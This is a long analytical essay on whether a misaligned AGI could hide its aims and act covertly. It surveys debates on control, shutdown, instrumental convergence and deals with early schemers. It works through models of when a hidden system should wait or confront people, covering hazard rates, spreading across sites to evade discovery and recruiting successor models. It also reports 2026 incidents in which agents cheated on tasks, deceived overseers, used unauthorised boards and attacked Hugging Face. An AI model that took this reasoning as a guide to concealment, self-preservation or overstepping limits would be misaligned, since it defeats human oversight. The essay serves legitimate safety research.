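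AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies that the cautious organisations won't determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but the actors that matter most in the *AI 2027* scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and want to use them as soon as possible.

This is a strong reply on covert autonomy, because Cotra expects a rogue deployment to start inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. That is good evidence that the public can be slow to take up a new capability, but we can infer little from it about a company that is handing its own research to AI.

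AI Futures Project is less convincing on the distinction between intelligence and power. It argues that although nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, and a large enough gap in intelligence would matter in the same obvious way. This answers the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't show how a system would turn its advantage into control of anything.

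The two groups later narrowed the dispute considerably in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think building one would require a slow process of learning from the real world.

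A misaligned AGI that could do most intellectual work would come close to that description, and the closer it came, the less reassurance the general framework would offer. Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but progress in mathematics by late 2026 makes that forecast look too slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say a technical breakthrough shouldn't by itself make anyone doubt their view, since their argument is about the speed of AI's effects. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, repeatedly making themselves better.

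Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control could hold even if their argument about the economy did not. In *Asterisk*, they and the *AI 2027* team recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over data centres, technology companies or government decisions. But the *AI 2027* team expects controls other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping.

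Much therefore depends on whether people maintain the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which concerns people misusing AI, they recommend spreading defences across society so that no single point of failure is decisive. This would give defenders redundancy too. But they describe the US government's record on this kind of work as underwhelming, which is a problem for anyone relying on institutions to catch a system its developer missed.

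### How confident experts are about the off switch

AI experts disagree about whether switching off a system would be easy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in AI. Only 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

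On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer to the statement about turning AIs off was 2.93 among academics, 2.71 in industry and 1.29 among safety researchers. Agreement was also less common among people who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the part of safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In that group, 15% agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

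Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. That may be right, but people who already worry about losing control of AI also have more reason to learn them. A short reading assignment in Field's survey did not clearly change anyone's views.

The sample was small and may not have been representative. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and at most around ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Someone could reject the word "always" in the statement and still expect a shutdown to work nearly every time. The statement is also about AIs that "behave badly", which a patient system would avoid doing where anyone could see.

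## The view that concealment is not the main question

Some writers reject the idea of an AI scheming in secret because they expect people to hand over control openly, as AI systems become cheaper and better at the work. No system would then need to deceive anyone. Others reject it because they doubt that AI systems will have aims that last long enough to be worth hiding.

### Handing over control in the open

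In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. They attribute this partly to deliberate choices such as voting, striking and boycotting, but think a more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most businesses have to pay people and sell them things they want. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will follow orders.

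AI could end this dependence. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Society could drift away from what people want without any "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems", even if every AI followed its instructions.

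People also can't count on one institution to make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The more it costs companies to follow rules requiring human oversight, the more they gain by getting around them.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the "production web", a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster too. Eventually they trade in a closed loop and have no business reason to protect human wellbeing.

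In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also thinks that catastrophe probably wouldn't come from a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. His account has no single mastermind. He describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning gets better and better at delivering whatever people can measure. But he adds that AI training, like a competitive economy, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, and that these might come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown.

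Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out human resistance. People act on what they expect to happen, as when customers who fear a bank failure withdraw their money and cause it. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

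This makes a smooth, unopposed handover less plausible, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think opposition would weaken over time, since strikers have little leverage over an employer that doesn't need them and automated security forces would not refuse orders out of conscience. People would therefore have to resist early, when the harm was still hard to see.

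### Why drift and strategy look alike

A system that earns autonomy as a strategy behaves well because it expects to use the extra freedom for its own aims. In gradual disempowerment, people grant the freedom because they benefit from it, and the system may have no further plans for it.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI choose its suppliers, then set its prices, and three years later control most of its budget, with profits rising at every stage. The record would look the same whether the AI was patiently scheming or was an ordinary system whose owner was trying to keep up with competitors. Even a well-meaning AI might accept the same duties, because money and authority help with good aims too, but it would have a reason to stop if going further meant deceiving people.

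In both processes, the AI would be useful to somebody throughout, and the warning signs would have innocent explanations. Neither would look much like a war between humanity and machines, since both sides in a war usually know they are fighting. Anyone who demanded drastic action would risk looking foolish, and would also have to persuade companies, governments and customers who wanted different things.

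Replacing the retailer's AI with one that had different aims might ruin a schemer's plan, but it would not affect the drift, because the new AI would take over the same duties for the same commercial reasons. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

Their argument shows that people could lose control without being deceived, but it gives no reason to think they won't also be deceived. A system with hidden aims would also benefit if people handed over authority freely, because it would have to do less to get it.

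### Whether the motive would exist

Philosophers who doubt the schemer's motive mostly criticise the thesis of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
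3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter to him too. Gallow similarly argues that becoming a billionaire would be useful but isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

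To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. No outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and learning how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. Given any two actions, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either. With more options, she tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep more choices open or preserve her present desires.

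The second bias, towards keeping choices open, appears in a game where Sia can take today's prize and stop, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, she takes the first only if it is her favourite, so she waits nine times out of ten. But keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow also imagines offering her a safe exit or a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again each time she survives. The roulette leads to more choices, so a randomly motivated Sia is more likely to play than to leave.

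The bias towards preserving desires counts against doubts that AI systems would have lasting aims. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of two outcomes, whereas changing them leads to a single, third outcome. If her liking for each of the three outcomes is an independent draw from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, but an agent might still preserve them even if this is right.

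An obvious objection to Gallow's model is that an agent that likes one possible world will probably like a very similar one, so its desires would not be independent. Gallow replies that anyone who rejects this way of assigning probabilities should propose another. This is a fair challenge to people who argue from what "most" goals would favour. It matters less to Cotra, who argues that a particular kind of training would produce a particular kind of motive.

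Thorstad discusses training, mainly in connection with the third claim. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Training does go wrong in odd ways, as when an agent rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems and that modern language models understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

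That answer is good evidence of understanding but weak evidence of motive. Alex, the AI in Cotra's story, would give the same answer because it can predict what its judges will like.

Thorstad also challenges the counting behind Turner and colleagues' theorem, which treats shutdown as a single state among many. Suppose designers replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting then implies that most goals favour Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers have an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would notice that the Dreamland states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

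Thorstad's earlier paper calls a related difficulty the "wise fool" problem. The theorems are about agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but the agents as modeled are too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so.

These objections weaken the third claim most, but covert autonomy doesn't need that claim, since a system could hide its aims for a year without wanting to rule anyone. It does need something like the second claim, at least as a motive for the system to stay in operation or pass on its aims, and the critics have shown that this motive depends on what the system wants and what its alternatives are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little unless we know an agent's final goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power,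 which a system still hiding from its developer would probably not have.

### A system that wants to be switched off

If an AI's motive to avoid shutdown depends on its goal, developers might choose a goal that makes it want to be shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AI systems whose *only* final goal is to be shut down. Developers would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them in return for useful work. In one example, a robot works in a locked room with its off button next door. If it learns to escape, it goes to the button and shuts itself down, so its escape works as a tripwire.

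Soares and colleagues object that a shutdown-seeking system would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, since the system ends up off and its developers can design the next one better. They also suggest shutting the system down slowly, so that misbehaving is a less effective way to reach its goal than working.

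Training might still give a system the wrong goal, such as pressing the button for its own sake, and the system might then disable the shutdown so that it could keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their proposal doesn't solve the treacherous turn, because a dangerous system could imitate a safe one during testing. The proposal could therefore make a misaligned AGI less likely, but it offers little protection once developers have unknowingly built one.

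### The dispute over the word "rogue"

After AI agents got out of their test environments in several incidents in 2026, journalists wrote headlines about agents "going rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and obscures more important issues. The incidents give this complaint some support. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on tasks the company had set them, and another group of agents took over an old German-language wiki to work on their tasks together.

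METR's term "rogue deployment" covers agents running without people's knowledge or permission, whatever their motive. Agents that secretly continued assigned work on computers nobody had allowed them to use could therefore qualify, even though "rogue" suggests that an agent has turned against its employer, and one that breaks rules to finish its assignment hasn't clearly done that. Agents with an assigned task may also deceive people, as some of the agents on the wiki did when they pretended to be its administrator.

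### Would a system with short-term aims hedge?

A misaligned AGI would usually have little reason to insure itself against shutdown, as with Carlsmith's ten-minute coding task. In an example of Gallow's, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by improving itself first.

The value of insurance against shutdown depends on how long a task takes. Suppose there is a steady 5% chance each month that people switch a system off for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The chance that they interrupt a one-hour task is about 0.007%, so almost any precaution would take more effort than it is worth. For a task that takes a year, the chance is about 46%, and protection could be very valuable.

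There are exceptions. If the task involves cheating, people may be likely to stop the system within the hour, which gives it an immediate reason to hide. A modest aim can also have no clear end. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it is 99.999% sure it has succeeded, but it can still use more resources to reduce the remaining doubt. They call this "entrenchment". It occurs only if the agent maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain and cares only about reaching its target. A deadline may prevent entrenchment, unless the agent is unsure of the time.

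An aim that people would call short-term might therefore still lead a system to hedge if it can never be sure it has finished. A system whose aim really ends at a set time has no reason to protect itself afterward.

### Could a group last without a planner?

A group can last longer than any of its members plans for. Suppose each agent works for an hour and leaves notes that help later agents with similar tasks. If each agent draws an average of 0.9 later agents into a shared project, the project shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after fifty rounds. If the average is 1.02, it grows to about 2.7 times that size. No agent has to care whether the project survives. Christiano's "greedy" patterns could spread similarly, because the ones that expand are the ones people later find.

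The July incident shows that separate agents can form such a group. Techdirt, quoting Cotra, reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. But the incident doesn't show that a group could last for months. OpenAI was still running the agents and setting their tasks. Without a supply of similar agents with similar tasks, a project like this would probably end. If no member cares about the project's future, none has a reason to prepare for a shutdown.

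The production web would be much harder to stop, because people would rely on its products and each company would have its own reasons to stay in business. It could operate openly for years without any AI planning for it to last.

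## Whether waiting would pay

A misaligned AGI that stays hidden gives up whatever chance it has now in the hope of a better one later. Simple decision models can show how much better the later chance would have to be to make waiting worthwhile.

### A model with no room for patience

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares two strategies for a misaligned AGI. The AGI can cooperate permanently, or it can "confront" people by taking control so that they can no longer switch it off.

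Time passes in steps, and the AGI earns a reward r in every step while it is running. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the future, because a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. While the AGI cooperates, there is a chance p in each step that people shut it down permanently. Its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ, so cooperating for good is worth

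V(cooperate) = r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Confronting people takes up the first step and has a one-off cost, C. After that nobody can shut the AGI down, and it earns r in every later step:

V(confront) = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Cooperating is then worth about 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C, so confronting is better if C is below 48.75r. The AGI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate a 1% risk of shutdown per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk would give up only about 3.7 steps' worth. An agent with γ = 0.5 would not confront people even if C were zero and it had a 50% chance of being shut down after each step.

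The agents that care most about the future therefore have the most reason to fight at once. This is almost the opposite of the patient system that defenders of the hiding scenario describe. It follows from assuming that confrontation always succeeds and that neither the AGI's losses from fighting nor the risk of shutdown ever changes. If fighting is worthwhile at all under these assumptions, delay only adds risk, so the AGI fights in the first step or never. Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced those losses, but an AGI in hiding would be waiting for exactly those changes.

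The result changes substantially if confrontation can fail. The following calculation extends the model and is not one of its published results. Suppose that confrontation succeeds with probability q, that a failed attempt ends in shutdown, and that C is zero. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, confronting is worth 99qr, which beats cooperating only if q is above about 51%. An AGI with a 10% chance of succeeding would do better to cooperate, and it might do better still to cooperate until its chances improved.

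Saklakov also argues that peace can't be stable if the AGI would lose nothing by confronting people, because they would see this and shut it down first. The argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. People don't know the incentives of a system with hidden aims, so they might leave it running for a long time even though they would shut it down if they knew its aims.

### How fast its prospects would have to improve

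The calculation that follows is an original illustration, not a published model. Suppose the AGI gets one attempt at whatever it is waiting to do, and an attempt at time t would succeed with probability q(t). Let h be the monthly hazard rate, the risk of discovery or shutdown. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less the AGI values success for each month of delay. If h and δ are constant, the value today of planning to act at time t is proportional to

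q(t) × e^(−(h + δ)t).

Waiting a little longer increases this value as long as

q′(t) / q(t) > h + δ,

where q′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. In other words, the chance of success has to grow by a larger percentage each month than the hazard and discount rates combined. If it is 10% now and will be 10.5% next month, it is growing at 5% a month. That justifies waiting if h and δ add up to 3%, but not if they add up to 7%. In Saklakov's model the chance of success is always 100%, so it has no growth to set against the risk.

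Suppose the AGI doesn't discount the future, has a 10% chance of success if it acts now, and would have a 40% chance in 24 months.

| Monthly hazard | Chance of lasting 24 months | Chance of lasting and then succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 31% |
| 5% | 29% | 12% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% |

Acting now offers a 10% chance of success. Waiting two years is much better if the monthly hazard is 1%, barely better at 5% and much worse at 10%. The two choices are equal at about 5.6%. At a 5% hazard, a discount rate of just 1% a month would make acting now the better choice.

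The AGI could also wait for less than two years. If its chance of success rises by the same 1.25 percentage points every month, the relative growth slows from 12.5% a month at the start to about 3% at the end. With a hazard of 5%, the best time to act is then a little before the end of the first year, when its overall chance is about 13.5%. With a hazard of 10%, it should wait about six weeks, which gains it almost nothing. A system can therefore have a good reason to wait for months but not for years.

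The illustration leaves out several things that could matter a great deal:

- *What the system gets while it waits.* An AGI that achieved some of its aims every month it stayed hidden would have a reason to wait even if its chance of success never improved. It might never make an attempt at all.
- *Changes in the hazard.* The system might become easier to notice as it gained influence, and people's methods for finding it might improve. Growth in q could then bring growth in h.
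- *Sudden progress.* The condition compares one moment with the next. A system that expected a large jump in its abilities in six months could sensibly sit through five months of no growth.
- *The aftermath of failure.* Failure counts as zero, but a failed attempt might make things worse for the system's aims by putting people on guard against later models.
- *What the system knows.* It would have to estimate q and h, and it could badly misjudge both.

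If the AGI is uncertain about the hazard, surviving gives it more reason to keep waiting. Suppose it thinks that a monthly hazard of 1% and one of 10% are equally likely. If it is still running after a year, it should put about 76% on the lower figure, because it would probably not have lasted that long under the higher one. A system that had already been hidden for a year would therefore be a more patient opponent than one that had just started. The actual hazard would depend on monitoring and can't be determined by arithmetic alone.

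### Whether spreading out would help

The hazard also depends on how the system insures itself, since redundancy gives people more to find. Suppose, again for illustration, that people have a 2% chance each month of exposing any given site. A system at one site then has a 0.98¹², or 78%, chance of lasting a year. If it runs at ten sites and exposing one reveals them all, that chance falls to 0.98¹²⁰, or 9%.

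Spreading across ten sites protects the system from being wiped out much better than it protects its secrecy. If finding one site doesn't help people find the others, the chance that they find all ten within the year is about one in five million, and on average about eight sites are left. But there is a 91% chance that they find at least one, and they would then know that something was wrong, even though most of the system was still running.

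Real cases would fall in between. With the same 2% figure, ten sites are safer than one only if each discovery has less than about an 11% chance of exposing the whole system. That would be hard to achieve with copies that share the same weights and aims.

### Successor models

Even perfect concealment would not eliminate the risk of shutdown, because developers replace models for commercial reasons. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is much less valuable to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner could replace the older system with a better one without suspecting it of plotting anything. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

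Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how waiting could fail a misaligned system. In its fictional example, in March 2028 a model called CoCo-Q wants to take power but knows it isn't capable enough. It mostly does what people ask, with some subtle sabotage of safety research. It looks for an opportunity but never finds one worth the risk of being caught. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q stayed hidden, but waiting may have done nothing for its own aims.

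To benefit from a successor's power, an early system needs the successor both to gain power and to be willing to use it for the early system's aims. Redwood Research considers three ways the second condition could hold, and sees problems with all of them:

| Route | Why a successor would serve the older system's aims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Similar training gives it similar aims | Many different aims are consistent with good performance, and an AI that cares about *itself* gains nothing from a newer one that does the same |
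| Trading | It rewards the older system for helping it | The two can't make an agreement before the successor exists |
| Alignment | The older system influences its training | The developer failed to align the older system, which would now have to do better in secret and with less feedback |

Trading is difficult in the same way as helping the attackers of your own besieged city and hoping they will be grateful. The developer partly controls convergence, since changing the training data between generations could make shared aims less likely. Alignment looks more promising for a system that does most of the work of designing the next model, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. But such a system might not have had time to work out its own aims, and so might not know which ones to pass on.

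How much this matters depends on how often models change. Suppose a developer replaces its model every six months, so a two-year project must survive four replacements. If each successor has a 50% chance of continuing the project, it has only a 6% chance of surviving all four. That is equivalent to a monthly hazard of about 11%, even without any risk of discovery. If each successor has a 90% chance of continuing, the project has a 66% chance of surviving, equivalent to a monthly hazard of less than 2%. If waiting two years would raise an AGI's chance of success from 10% to 40%, the wait is worthwhile only when each successor has at least a 71% chance of continuing the project.

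People who expect a patient system to last can reply that it would recruit its successors. Cotra argues that a hidden group would grow stronger with every release if it took in each new model. AI Futures Project imagines a similar alliance between competitors. In its scenario, Agent-4 comes into contact with Deep-1, the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned and has been instructed to study Agent-4. Deep-1 secretly agrees to cooperate, because either AI alone would probably end up powerless relative to the United States. Each would like to betray the other once it could seize power alone, but they merge so thoroughly that neither gets the chance.

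This plausibly explains why two misaligned AIs might cooperate, but it supports the reply less than it seems to, because Deep-1 is weaker than Agent-4 and becomes much more capable by learning from it. A successor would usually be stronger than the model trying to recruit it, so it would have less to gain. It could accept whatever help the older system had already given and then ignore that system, or report it to the developer and earn people's trust. Recruitment seems most likely if the models already have similar aims, or if the older system controls something the newer one needs.

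### Rival AIs

A developer's next model is not the only possible competitor. If other AIs have incompatible aims, a system might have to come out ahead of them as well as escape human control. Suppose there are N contenders, counting the system itself, and each has an equal chance of coming out on top. The chance of final success is then q/N, and waiting pays only if

q′(t) / q(t) > h + δ + N′(t) / N(t).

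Growth in the number of contenders has the same kind of effect as an increase in the hazard. Before accounting for h and δ, the system's chance rises by half if q triples in a year while N doubles, and falls by a third if q doubles while N triples. A slowly improving system in a crowded field could have reason to act early, even with poor odds, because its odds would only get worse. Early attempts would be dangerous, but people could learn from some that failed. The assumption of equal chances is crude, since an early start might be a large advantage and some AIs might form alliances.

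AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which a rival makes waiting pointless. By late November 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They could gather more resources, but the US has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3, a rival AI that is mostly aligned with people. If they waited, Elara-3 would soon be far ahead of them and their chance of success would fall, so no hazard rate, however low, could justify delay. Instead, they use the threat they already pose to negotiate for three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth.

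Competition might also make AIs behave better. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that if people can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition limits how badly each treats them. A single dominant superintelligence would have a different reason for restraint, because it would benefit from what people kept producing. This argument mainly concerns how people would fare under AIs that had already stopped hiding. A rival that treated people well could still be a serious obstacle for a system deciding whether to wait.

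### Bargaining instead of waiting

Waiting looks better to a system that has no acceptable alternative. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law leaves a misaligned AGI without one, because its developer owns it, all its time and everything it earns, so it can't openly pursue its own aims. They model the result as a game in which people and the AGI can each attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AGI down or retraining it.

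| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer the 3,000 they would get from peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would add little, since it already expects to be shut down. People also could not credibly promise to respect a legal right not to be shut down as AIs became more capable.

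Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AGI might, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use as it liked. No court could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because there might be nobody left to sue. But a long series of ordinary exchanges could make peace worth more than victory. On the figures in the table, future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side. Even that would not guarantee peace, since a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack.

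The game has no option of hiding now and attacking later, so it can't show how long a system would wait. It does suggest that a system might decide differently if it could pursue some of its aims openly, because it would gain less by concealing them, or if it valued future trade, because it would have more to lose by attacking.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) argues that this kind of peace lasts only while the AI gains enough from it. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of its output that depends on their cooperation, unless they can still seriously harm it. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up no more than 5% of all resources. If people needed 10% to be as well off as they were before AI, no voluntary bargain would give them that much. Salib and Goldstein expect people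 to remain useful for a long time through comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even with someone who is worse at everything. Mohseni replies that what people add must also be worth more than the share they need.

Mohseni also describes a commitment problem. An AI that is growing more powerful can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to, so people may prefer to halt it while they can, even if a lasting deal would be better for both sides. A mechanism that binds the AI is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage.

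But people's power to halt an AI also gives the AI a reason to hide. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common. Mohseni finds that a highly capable AI will then conceal its ability whenever it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so, where V is how much it values continuing to run and η is the chance that an evaluation catches it. If V is 100 and η is 30%, it will hide whenever it gives up less than 70. An aligned AI that valued continuing to run would do the same, so in this model hidden ability is not evidence of hidden aims. Mohseni recommends that people not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

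Redwood Research would offer a deal to systems like CoCo-Q, which themselves have little chance of taking over. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and help make later models safe. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. People would have a great advantage over a future AI that might make a better offer, because they already exist and can negotiate.

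Such deals suit weak systems best. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks there is a 25% chance that people will deliver what they promise. If it has a 1% chance of winning everything by waiting, it should accept any offer worth more than 4% of everything. If its chance is 10%, it needs more than 40%, and if its chance is 40%, no offer is large enough. The systems with the most to gain by waiting are therefore the hardest to persuade, although an AI with modest aims might settle for much less.

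*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the value of a deal as roughly the product of what each side would gain and how far each can trust the other, so a deal fails if any of these four factors is close to zero. An AI might suspect that the offer was a test, since developers often deceive models in experiments. It can't legally own money, so people could take back a payment. An AI company can't promise a share of humanity's future resources, and people can't easily check an AI's promise not to seize power later. If AI progresses very quickly, there may also be little time between when developers can control a system without a deal and when it is too powerful to want one. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, such as an immediate payment for evidence of misalignment.

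A little experimental evidence suggests that a model will take an offer. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and added an offer to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. An AI also gives up much less by objecting to a task than by abandoning a long-term plan.

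If a developer paid an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming, the AI might scheme to have evidence to sell. Salib told Transformer that confessing could also leave the AI worse off, because its developer might then modify it or decide not to deploy it. An AI that expected this might prefer to stay hidden even if its chance of success was small.

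## Whether concealment could last for months or years

Nobody has measured the hazard rate for a misaligned AGI because none is known to exist. The closest evidence is about AI agents that already work inside AI companies, and most of it comes from 2026.

### What agents could do in early 2026

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

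METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

| | Reasons for concern | Reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Agents finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check | They are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary |
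| **Motive** | On hard tasks they routinely deceive people or overstep their instructions in order to finish, or to seem to | METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| **Opportunity** | The quality of monitoring varies | Monitoring has caught many cases, and the best models still need readable reasoning for hard tasks |

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It wrote in its progress report that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

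Both parts of that conclusion assume that the company is already looking, so they don't settle how long a small deployment could last if nobody suspected it. They also describe the models of early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and Cotra expects the same in her forecast for February 2027.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. Any bias from these compromises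 probably made the result more reassuring.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report had appeared by early December. In October, METR published a narrower assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own internal document and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. A review of one company's document is a poor substitute for new tests at four companies, so it remains unclear how much better agents have become at hiding since March.

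### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and files went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

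Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates on which the two companies responded. Together, the two accounts produce this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start using unauthorised message boards during training |
| July 4–6 | Agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI investigates, pauses some tests and moves to a fresh system, which erases earlier messages |
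| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests start another board, and over 50 join within hours |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same time |
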